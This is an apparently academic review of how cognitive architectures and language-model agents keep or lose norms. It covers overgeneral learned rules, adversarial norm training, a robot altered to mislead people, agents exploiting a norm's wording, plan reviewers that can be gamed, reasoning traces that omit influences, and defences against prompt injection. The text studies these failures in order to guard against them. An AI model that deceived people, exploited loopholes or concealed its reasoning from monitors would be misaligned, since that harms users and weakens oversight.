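Completing missions is also weak evidence of a pilot's values. Suppose a commander orders a strike and an airliner strays into the area. One pilot breaks off because its orders forbid firing near civilian aircraft, and another because it gives weight to the passengers' lives. Both fly the same course, so counting completed missions cannot distinguish them. An experimenter would have to send the airliner into missions whose orders do not mention civilians. A pilot that readily accepts new orders might do well in the exercise but badly in this experiment.

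Unlike TacAir-Soar, which received new orders from outside, goal-reasoning agents set themselves new goals when something unexpected happens. ARTUE, which Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha presented in 2010, compares its observations with what it expected from its plan. If the two differ, it looks for an explanation, checks whether the explanation calls for a new goal, and decides which goal to pursue first. A delivery robot that worked this way might notice that a door was unexpectedly hot, infer a fire behind it, and warn the patients before delivering the parcel.

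MIDCA, by Michael Cox and colleagues, adds a second cycle of reasoning that monitors the first. In one demonstration, an agent is stacking blocks when some catch fire. It can put out each fire as it starts, or work out that an arsonist is responsible and adopt the goal of catching the arsonist.

These agents can respond to events their original plan did not cover, but they still need to know which events matter. In ARTUE, rules written in advance link kinds of situation to goals. If the robot had a rule about threats to its parcel but none about threats to people, it would respond to the fire by saving the parcel.

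The freedom to change goals can also weaken a norm. Wray, Jones and Laird's driving prototype represents a speed limit as a goal, so an agent that can postpone any of its goals could postpone obeying the limit. Even a well-meant change can break a commitment. In the rescue missions, the utilitarian agent lost its assigned victim after stopping to help someone else. Goal reasoning therefore helps with the fourth test only if the value generates the goals and is not itself a goal the agent can drop.

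A norm expressed as a number can also fail in new situations if the number is no longer large enough. In the warehouse, a penalty of 5 kept the robot away from people when going round them was easy, but not when the detour was much longer.

### What an agent's own learning can remove

Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell described the problem of overgeneral chunks in 1986. A chunk is a learned rule, and it is overgeneral if it can fire in situations where the original reasoning would not have taken place. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the current Soar manual, counts a rule as correct if an agent that could not use it would have to think the problem through again and would reach the same result.

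Suppose the delivery robot has to choose between the ward and the corridor one night. It opens a substate, in which two rules propose the two routes and a third prohibits the ward because it is night and patients are asleep there. Only the corridor is left, so the robot selects it and records the choice in the state above. Chunking then traces this result back to its sources. It goes through the rule that recorded the choice and the rule that proposed the corridor, and collects the facts they tested, which are that there is a parcel for a certain room and that the corridor is open. By default, it does not trace the prohibition. The robot learns the following rule:

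*If there is a parcel for this room and the corridor is open, take the corridor.*

The learned rule contains nothing about night or sleeping patients. It does no harm after dark, but during the day patients recovering from operations practise walking in the corridor. Another rule in the same substate prohibits using the corridor at those times. The learned rule fires before any substate opens, so the prohibition never matches and the robot drives in among the patients.

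Here, the concern for patients only removed one of the alternatives. It was part of the reasoning that produced the result in the earlier example, where the robot worked out that the ward route would wake patients and learned to avoid it at night.

A setting called add-osk makes chunking include the conditions behind such preferences. The learned rule would then apply only at night, when patients are asleep in the ward. The setting is off by default because it slows the system down and not every agent needs it.

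The default also reflects the traditional view that, in a properly designed agent, preferences in a substate speed up the search for a solution without affecting whether the solution is correct. A norm doesn't fit this view, because the ward route does deliver the parcel and only the norm makes it unacceptable.

A related mistake is possible even with the setting on. If the robot learns the ward route by day, when no rule prohibits the ward, chunking has no prohibition to trace. Unless some other rule tested the time of day, the robot may then take the same route at night. A designer can guard against this by making the prohibition also apply in the topmost state, where the robot selects the action of entering the ward. The prohibition would then overrule a learned preference for that route.

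Norms kept in long-term memory, like the warehouse robot's, raise a different problem. When an agent retrieves a fact directly into a substate, chunking treats the fact as local and leaves it out of the new rule's conditions. If the hospital later abolished a norm and deleted it from the robot's memory, the rules the robot had learned under that norm would remain. This behaviour is useful for an agent that learns from instruction, because it has to remember what to do after the instructor has left, and the manual describes how to use retrieved facts for this purpose. But the agent would also keep outdated lessons.

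The recent redesign of chunking makes each learned rule more important. An arithmetic agent that learned 1,263 rules in version 9.4 of Soar learns only 8 in version 9.6, because the new rules are much more general. A single rule about patients could therefore affect them in many situations that the robot had not met before, protecting them if the rule is correct or harming them if it has lost its norm.

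Designers can limit the risk by allowing chunking, which is off by default, only in chosen states, such as those where no norm is at stake. They can also make Soar stop after each new rule and then trace which earlier rules it came from. An engineer who did this after the first night would see that the corridor rule had lost its reference to the patients. Inspecting every rule becomes laborious in an agent that learns continually, but the rules are at least legible.

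Repairing a faulty rule after the robot has learned it is harder. *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (Laird, 1988) pointed out that chunking does not modify existing rules. Laird therefore left the faulty rule in memory and corrected the decisions it led to. He demonstrated this for knowledge about which action to choose and proposed extensions for other kinds. In the summary of a talk that year, he traced incorrect knowledge to invalid generalisations that the agent makes while solving a problem and then turns into rules. For example, a robot might infer from three quiet trips that it never wakes anybody, and chunking would make that inference permanent.

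Two years later, Laird et al. (1990), in *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance*, used outside guidance to correct a Soar agent's knowledge of its task, and demonstrated the method with a robot arm, a camera and real blocks. Repairs like these depend on someone or something revealing the mistake. A misplaced block is easy to see, but a robot that wakes patients still delivers its parcel, so nothing indicates that it should reconsider its route unless someone complains or a rule detects that a patient has woken.

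ACT-R agents can lose a norm more gradually, even when none of their rules is faulty. In the wallet example, rewards for keeping wallets were enough to make a mostly honest finder more likely to keep a wallet than to return it.

### Hostile teaching and moral axioms

An agent that learns its norms from people can learn bad ones. Olson (2022) discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began repeating offensive views soon after users started talking to it in 2016. Developers can try to remove such views from the training data, but Olson argues that some bad data will always remain. In his view, a system that learns its norms only from people has no basis for rejecting any of them, so its ideals will change with fashion.

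Olson and Forbus (2023) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*. Their program, from the same university as MoralDM, learns from statements such as "it is impermissible to smoke in a house". It stores the behaviour, the context and an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible). It combines statements from several teachers using Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of weighing evidence that can leave some belief uncommitted. The program calculates a lower and an upper limit for its confidence in each evaluation, and accepts the evaluation if the average of the two is at least 0.9.

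Suppose a teacher tells the program that kicking dogs is impermissible. The program assigns 0.8 of its belief to this claim and leaves 0.2 unassigned, so the limits are 0.8 and 1. Their average is 0.9, so the program accepts the norm. Other teachers, to whom it gives equal weight, then claim that kicking dogs is obligatory.

| Contrary lessons | Average for "impermissible" | Average for "obligatory" |
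|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

After three contrary lessons, the program believes it has a duty to kick dogs.

Olson and Forbus's remedy is a set of moral axioms that teachers cannot override. The version they tested had five. Four prohibit harming an agent, hindering someone's freedom, treating someone unfairly and hindering access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others. When the program evaluates an act, it first looks for facts that connect the act to an axiom. Its database classes dogs as agents and kicking an agent as a way of harming one, so the prohibition on harm applies to kicking a dog. The program treats this conclusion as knowledge. It relies on what teachers have told it only if it finds no connection to an axiom.

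To test this, Olson and Forbus took descriptions of misconduct from studies of moral development, in which psychologists ask questions such as whether an act would become acceptable if an authority permitted it. People tend to say no if the act is moral misconduct, such as hitting a brother, and yes if it only breaks a convention. Olson and Forbus reversed all the evaluations to create an "Inverted World", in which both hitting people and eating with one's fingers are obligatory. They trained two versions of the program on these reversed norms, one with the axioms and one without, and then questioned both about 109 different cases.

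The correct answer was to reject the Inverted World's norm in moral cases but adopt it for conventions, as a visitor might eat with their fingers where everyone else does.

| Cases | Correct with axioms | Correct without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral obligations | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms protected the moral prohibitions and hardly interfered with the learning of conventions. The program wrongly rejected only one convention, about talking back to a teacher, because it linked talking back to harm.

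The program did badly with obligations because, unlike prohibitions, they do not carry over from a general act to every specific form of it. A ban on all harm forbids every way of causing it, but a duty to help others does not require helping in every possible way. The program therefore could not infer from that duty that it had to share, or even reject the claim that one should not help an injured person. A hospital robot with these axioms might resist every attempt to teach it to hurt people, yet learn to drive past someone lying on the floor. Olson and Forbus suggest replacing the general duty with more specific ones, such as donating once a year, or having the program consider what would happen if it did not help.

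The two versions differ only in the axioms, so the comparison isolates their effect. But the same axioms also helped determine which answers counted as correct. Where the original studies disagreed about whether a case was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus labelled it in line with their principles, and they added missing concepts to the database by hand. The results show that the program can defend its designers' moral views, but they don't show that those views are right.

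Olson and Forbus chose the axioms themselves, drawing on the psychologists Lawrence Kohlberg and Elliot Turiel, who distinguished morality from convention. They regard some acts as wrong whatever a society believes. Some Brahmans believe it is wrong to eat chicken after a funeral because this harms a soul in the afterlife. Olson and Forbus reject this as a moral claim but allow that it could be a convention. A designer who shared the belief could add it to the program's facts about harm, and the program would then maintain the ban on chicken as firmly as the ban on kicking dogs.

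The attack on the program was also fairly simple, since the teachers misrepresented norms but not facts. According to Olson and Forbus, what an axiom means to an agent changes as the agent's concepts change. If an agent also learned facts from its teachers, a teacher might persuade it that dogs are machines. The prohibition on harming agents would remain but would no longer protect dogs.

This is still the most direct evidence for the fourth test, because an evaluation withstood deliberate pressure that completely overturned the version without axioms. However, it is evidence about judgements, since the program answered questions and had no goal that conflicted with its answers. A designer could turn each verdict of "impermissible" into a prohibition on the corresponding operator in a Soar agent, and then test whether the agent's conduct was as stable as the program's judgements.

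### Tampering with an ethical robot

Anyone who can edit the program can still change axioms that teachers cannot override. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed that a very small change can turn a helpful robot into a harmful one.

The experiment used two humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. One played a person who had to choose between two buttons, only one of which brought a reward. The other played an assistant that had the correct answer. About once a second, the assistant inferred from the person's movements which button they were approaching, then predicted and evaluated the outcome of each of five actions it could take. If the person was going the wrong way, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the correct button. Otherwise it did nothing.

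Vanderelst and Winfield then made a minor change to how the robot evaluated outcomes. In one version, the robot went to the rewarded button itself and ignored the person's interests. In another, it pointed the person towards the wrong button. The robot's predictions about the person worked in the same way throughout, and were as useful for misleading the person as for helping.

The experiment was small, and the robot playing the person always followed the assistant's advice. A human player might have stopped trusting the assistant after a few losses. These limitations hardly affect the main argument, which is about how the robot works, not how often people would be deceived. To help people effectively, a robot needs to know what they want and how they will react, and anyone who controls the robot can use that knowledge for other purposes.

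Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build. Whether that is true depends on how much the robot has to understand. A robot that stops in front of every obstacle protects people without knowing anything about their wishes or weaknesses, so someone who tampers with it has little to exploit. An implicit ethical agent, in Moor's sense, may therefore be less dangerous after tampering than an explicit one, even if the explicit agent makes better decisions beforehand.

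Putting a value in one place has a similar disadvantage. If a single Soar rule against harmful operators protected people in every task, losing that rule would end the protection in all tasks at once. Separate safety rules for each task would be harder to maintain but might not all fail together.

One defence is to check the robot's ethical component before anyone uses it. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, built a model of such a component and verified it by model checking, which systematically explores the states a model can reach. They confirmed that it would choose actions that kept people safe whenever it could. Repeating the check on the software a robot is running could reveal a dangerous alteration. But someone else must first choose suitable ethical priorities. If they ranked the hospital's equipment above its patients, the check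 could confirm that the robot did the same.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider another safeguard, in which the robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and stops working if it cannot. They think this is feasible but unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker. They conclude that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that preventing it is a task for law and regulation.

A robot may really have a value even if someone with access to its code could remove it. A brain injury can change a person's character too, but that doesn't show that their earlier concern for others wasn't real. Whether the robot's value was real matters less for safety, since a patient needs protection from the altered robot whatever it valued before.

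### Greater capability and open-ended work

As an agent learns more about the world, its norms may cover more situations. A program like Olson and Forbus's could learn that a cleaning fluid is poisonous and infer that spraying it near people is forbidden, even though nobody wrote a rule about cleaning fluids.

The same process can make a strict norm unworkable. A surgeon has to cut a patient to cure them, so the duty to cure conflicts with the ban on harm. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because these mark moral dilemmas, which an agent might resolve by comparing degrees of harm. Until the agent can do this, each new discovery that an ordinary activity causes harm could stop it from doing something useful. Its users would then have a strong reason to weaken or disable the axiom.

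An agent that plans better may find ways around the wording of a norm. The campus robot's planner found no permitted way to report who was in the washroom, but a more capable planner might find that the rule allows the robot to take a picture through the open door.

Vanderelst and Winfield add that an agent's ability to do harm grows with its understanding of people's preferences, emotions and weaknesses. An error in a simple robot's values might make someone lose a game, while the same error in a robot that understood its patients well could lead it to manipulate them. The more capable robot is more dangerous even if a norm fails equally often in both.

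Open-ended work also gives learning more time to change an agent. Kennedy and De Jong (2003) argue that continuous, long-term learning makes different demands from the usual training followed by testing. They recorded how Soar's learning developed over time and demonstrated a way to reduce the "utility problem", in which learned rules take more time to match than they save. Their concern was efficiency, but measures against this problem can affect norms. One possible remedy is to discard rules that an agent seldom uses, but a hospital robot might then lose its rule about what to do in a fire because it had not used it for years.

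The home-service robot, the storyteller and the warehouse robot faced much milder conditions in the experiments described earlier. Their builders ran the tests themselves, gave each agent one kind of job, and did not report trying to trick it or argue it out of its norms. A stronger test would leave a Soar robot's chunking on during months of hospital deliveries. An outside team would introduce wards, jobs and misleading instructions that were new to the designers, and count how many patients the robot disturbed. Testing a second robot with the same norms but no learning would show how much of any change came from learning. Without such a comparison, the hospital might notice faster deliveries but miss any effect of learning on how well the robot followed its norms.

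## Have cognitive architectures helped to align language-model agents?

Cognitive architectures have given developers of language-model agents a design vocabulary and some working mechanisms. It is less clear whether the architectures have made these agents better at keeping to goals or norms, because most work connecting the two fields argues for a gain in safety without measuring one.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, like those behind chatbots, uses memory and tools to plan and act. Suppose an office asks such an agent to book an employee a flight to Lisbon for at most €400. The office also has a norm that the agent may send passport details only to airlines.

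### Soar's memories in a language-model agent

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language-model agents with a framework called CoALA, which draws heavily on Soar. The paper starts by comparing language models to production rules. A production rule changes what is in working memory, and a language model similarly extends a text, giving each possible continuation a probability. The model therefore resembles an enormous set of production rules that nobody wrote by hand. Soar and similar architectures had already shown how to control production rules, so similar controls might suit a language model.

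The model retains no information between calls, so CoALA adds external memories. Working memory holds the current goal, recent observations and intermediate results. Episodic memory stores earlier bookings, and semantic memory stores facts such as the employee's passport number. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the agent's program code. In each cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

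Many agents of the time skipped part of this cycle. ReAct, an early design that alternates reasoning with action, proposes one action and takes it. Tree of Thoughts proposes, evaluates and selects, but its only external action is to submit the answer to a puzzle. Skipping evaluation and selection matters for norms because an agent that considers only one action cannot choose a better one.

Sumers and colleagues use CoALA to compare existing agents and suggest improvements, but report no experiment of their own. Like the Common Model of Cognition, CoALA holds current goals in working memory but has no separate place for standing values.

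### Where a prohibition would sit

The booking agent's model might propose three actions: pay the airline's €420 fare, buy a €380 ticket from a reseller that asks for the passport number, or ask the employee about flying a day later. Only the reseller's ticket meets the price limit straight away. The designer can put the passport norm in several places.

| Where the norm sits | What happens | How it can fail |
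|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The model reads the norm before it proposes anything | The model gives the norm too little weight |
| The evaluation step | A second call to a model checks each proposal | That model mistakes the reseller for an airline |
| Code that runs before any action | The program blocks messages containing the passport number unless they go to a listed airline | The agent sends a photograph of the passport |
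| Access to memory | The agent cannot read the passport number | The agent cannot book any flight that requires it |

The check in code most closely resembles a prohibition in Soar, because it applies however strongly the model favours the reseller. According to Sumers and colleagues, people can read code, but it is often brittle and covers only the situations its designer anticipated, whereas the model's weights are hard to interpret but cope better with new situations. They recommend using code sparingly, which makes sense for an agent that has to be flexible, but an office worried about identity theft might want more of it.

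A norm in the instructions can work only if it is in the text sent to the model. The program uses a template to assemble that text for each call from part of working memory. If a programmer includes the price limit in the template but leaves out the line for the passport norm, the booking agent can fail to follow the norm. In ACT-R, the finder of a wallet can also forget to return it, but there the cause is that the goal has lost activation.

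Learning creates a second risk. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, saves working code as skills to reuse later. The booking agent might save "buy from the reseller" after a domestic trip that required no passport, then reuse it for Lisbon. Soar's overgeneral chunks cause the same kind of mistake. Sumers and colleagues warn that letting an agent write to its procedural memory is much riskier than letting it store facts or episodes, because the agent can introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions. In their own example, a shopping assistant can read its code but not change it.

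### What has migrated and what has not

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compared the mechanisms of ten older architectures with those of eight general frameworks for building agents and 42 more specialised systems and studies, as of 26 July 2026. Fan and Lan graded each match from D0, a mere resemblance, to D4, where experience changes how the mechanism controls the agent. The table shows four of the ten older architectures. BDI is a family of agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions, and MIDCA is the architecture with a second cycle that monitors the first.

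| Architecture | What modern systems do | What none of the reviewed systems combines |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Learn from outcomes what to store and retrieve | The availability of a memory, the time it takes to retrieve and its usefulness for action |
| Soar | Diagnose failures, undo steps and learn from mistakes | A specific type of impasse, a protected subproblem and a learned rule with the right conditions |
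| BDI | Keep explicit goals and plans | Rules for continuing, reconsidering, delegating, suspending and abandoning a commitment |
| MIDCA | Improve their methods between runs | A diagnosis that replaces the method during a run |

Fan and Lan found that modern systems had often arrived at similar mechanisms independently, so a resemblance to Soar is not evidence that Soar helped anyone build the system. Their grades are provisional because a single person assigned them, and they do not claim that the older mechanisms improve performance. They examined how Clarion's explicit and implicit levels interact but not its drives, so their comparison does not show whether modern systems have adopted any of the older architectures' motivational mechanisms.

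At D2, an agent has an explicit record, such as a stored intention. At D3, a trigger makes the mechanism control what the agent does. Fan and Lan's most useful point for alignment is their argument that agents often fall short of D3 because the record has no authority over what the agent does, not because it is missing. For example, the booking agent could store the passport norm in perfect English while its program sends messages without consulting it. Such a norm would fail even the first of the four tests for a value, because it would never change a choice.

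They propose separating suggestion from authority:

p = LLM(w, i, q)

a = G(x, p)

The language model produces a proposal from the contents of working memory, the current intention and any failure the agent is handling. A governor outside the model then chooses the action based on that proposal and the agent's whole state. If that state includes the passport norm, the governor can refuse the reseller even when the model recommends it. According to Fan and Lan, the governor in many current frameworks is implicit in application code or is just another model call.

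A persistent intention also has drawbacks. Fan and Lan write that their proposal could fail through stale commitments, switching back and forth, or stopping too early. The booking agent should keep to the Lisbon trip when a website advertises Madrid, but not after the employee's meeting has been cancelled.

### Language models inside Clarion and Soar

Other researchers have done the reverse and put language models into cognitive architectures. Sun uses them for Clarion's implicit level, in place of its small neural networks, and keeps rules at the explicit level. In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2025), he defends this choice by comparing language models to human intuition. Among other evidence, he cites an experiment in which a model correctly predicted 74.5 per cent of the time what someone with a false belief would do, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. This supports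 the comparison with intuition, but it doesn't show that the model would behave safely, because an agent can use good intuitions about other people's beliefs to help or to deceive them.

Sun uses two examples to illustrate how the parts of the combined system would interact, but reports no experiment with either. In one, someone asks an agent in an unfamiliar house to bring a knife. The agent has no rule for this, but its language model suggests looking in the kitchen. The agent finds and delivers the knife, then receives a reward for satisfying drives such as achievement. In the other, the agent has to work out how to plant four trees at equal distances from each other. In the knife example, the agent never considers why the person wants a knife, although Clarion's drive to care for others could in principle prompt it to.

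In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), Sun claims that human-like motives would make language models more autonomous, more consistent and better aligned with human values. Autonomy and alignment can conflict, because an agent that sets more of its own goals has more chances to choose ones that people dislike.

His detailed design also moves much of the motivation into language models. One model can activate the drives, another can set goals, and a third can estimate how well an outcome satisfied the drives, which determines the reward. People could still read the label "nurturance" and its current strength, but they could not see why a model had judged, for example, that a frightened caller needed little care.

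The choice between the two levels is still random, so a rule cannot guarantee that an action is blocked. However, Sun also uses the explicit level to check, correct or replace the language models' output. A designer could make that check compulsory for important norms.

The Soar group has used language models mainly as a source of knowledge about tasks. In 2023, James Kirk, Robert Wray, Peter Lindes and John Laird tested a Soar agent that asked a language model how to do chores such as tidying a kitchen. The agent collected several answers, checked whether it could understand them and carry them out in its surroundings, had the model repair faulty ones, and chose among the results. Task completion was 77 to 94 per cent without supervision, and 100 per cent when a person could confirm or reject the agent's choices.

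This result shows a benefit from combining the language model with Soar, but it measures how much of the chores the agent completed, not whether it respected norms. The same division of labour could still work for norms. The language model supplies candidates from its broad knowledge of kitchens, and Soar's rules select the ones the robot can use. A rule that rejects any plan to store bleach beside food would fit into this process, as long as the agent could recognise bleach.

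### The case for goals that people can read

In *Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics*, Bickley and Torgler (2023) argue that architectures can make AI more transparent, explainable and accountable. An architecture has separate parts for setting goals, planning and acting, which makes it easier to find the part that failed. If the booking agent leaked a passport number, an investigator could check whether it lacked the norm, failed to retrieve it or gave the price limit more weight, and then repair that part. Bickley and Torgler want people to understand machines in terms of their equivalents of motives, attitudes and values. Scheutz's case for explicit ethical agents also supports this approach, since an investigator can inspect the norms that such an agent represents.

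Seth Herd, who worked in computational cognitive neuroscience before moving to alignment research, makes a similar case for agents built around language models. He expects developers to add memory and executive control to these models because this will make them more capable. In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, he argues that such agents have large advantages for alignment over other realistic routes to artificial general intelligence. People can state an agent's main goals in ordinary language and oversee the reasoning it writes down. Developers can combine these measures with training, and companies are more likely to adopt them voluntarily because they cost little.

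Herd proposes having a separate instance of a language model review the agent's plans. He contrasts this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on its own responses after it has criticised and revised them using written principles. Herd's reviewer would instead veto or change a plan before the agent carried it out. For example, it could stop the booking agent from sending the passport number to the reseller, even if training had left the agent willing to do so.

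His later essay, *System 2 alignment*, extends the review to the agent's own thinking, to prevent dangerous changes in how it interprets its goals. For example, the agent might gradually come to read "send passport details only to airlines" as "send them only to reputable travel companies", even though the stored sentence stayed the same.

*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion from a problem in deep learning. Developers ordinarily train a neural network by encoding its goal in a mathematical function, and the essay argues that the architecture of language agents helps with the safety problems of systems trained this way. A goal in English is easier to write than such a function and easier to edit, since the office can change €400 to €500 without retraining anything.

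### How much of a decision can people read?

A system can be hard to understand even when each of its rules is readable. TacAir-Soar, the simulated pilot, had more than 8,000 rules. An engineer could read any one of them, but 8,000 rules form about 32 million pairs, and an unwanted action may depend on several rules that are harmless separately. Soar can trace the rules that contributed to a decision, and the usual reply is that an investigator needs only those. Such a trace works well for explaining a past mistake but is less useful for predicting what the agent will do in a new situation.

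Decisions also depend partly on learned numbers. In ACT-R, an observer can see that keeping a wallet has a higher utility than returning it, but cannot tell from that number which of many rewards made the difference. Designers can reduce this problem by putting important norms into conditions or prohibitions that learning does not change, and using learned numbers only for less important choices.

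In a hybrid system, the language model may still make the hardest judgements. The booking agent's rule about airlines is clear, but applying it requires deciding whether an unfamiliar website belongs to an airline. If the language model decides, the rule depends on a judgement that nobody can read. Herd's reviewer has the same problem, and it could make the same mistakes as the agent if both run on the same model. If developers also trained the agent on which plans had passed review, it might learn to make harmful plans look harmless.

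Supporters can reply that the surrounding program limits the damage from a bad judgement. It could hold every message containing passport data until a person approved it, or approve only addresses from a fixed list. Fan and Lan also describe KnowNo, a system that requests human help when it is uncertain. These measures work best when the agent or program detects that something is doubtful, and a model that is confidently wrong about the website would not request help.

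### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to offer the same transparency without a cognitive architecture, but the text may leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where a model had used them. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current models omit such influences, but they show that fluent reasoning can be incomplete.

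A Soar trace has an advantage here because it lists the rules that produced the result. If the trace shows that a rule blocked the message to the reseller, that rule caused the refusal. This advantage is lost when a rule passes a question to a language model, because the trace then records the model's answer but not what led to it.

Written reasoning, however, covers more than a record of rules and actions. The booking agent might write that the reseller's website looks suspicious even though no programmer wrote a rule about suspicious websites. Someone monitoring the agent would do well to read both its reasoning and its record, and treat a disagreement between them as a warning.

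### Measured effects

Some of the most direct evidence for enforcing norms outside the model comes from computer security. CaMeL, a 2025 defence from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. It turns the user's request into a program that sets the steps in advance, and code then checks where each piece of data may go. The protected agent completed 77 per cent of a set of test tasks with a security guarantee, while an unprotected one completed 84 per cent.

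CaMeL resembles Fan and Lan's separation of a model that proposes from a governor that decides, though it does not descend from Soar or ACT-R. In the Lisbon example, it could prevent a sentence on the reseller's website from causing the agent to send the passport number elsewhere. However, the agent completes somewhat fewer tasks with CaMeL. The guarantee also covers only the policies people have written, so CaMeL would enforce a badly chosen list of airlines as strictly as a good one.

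In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task within the norm about twice as often when the researchers told it the norm as when it had to discover it. Making a norm explicit can therefore have a large effect even without a special architecture. The comparison does not show whether storing the norm in a separate memory, or giving a governor the power to enforce it, would work better than telling the model.

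To isolate the contribution of such a structure, Fan and Lan recommend comparing agents that have the same model, instructions, tools, environment and budget, and recording their costs, retries and interruptions as well as their success. For the booking agent, researchers would run hundreds of trips with the passport norm in the instructions, then the same trips with a governor added. They would count completed bookings and needless refusals as well as leaked passport numbers, because an agent could avoid leaks by refusing every booking.
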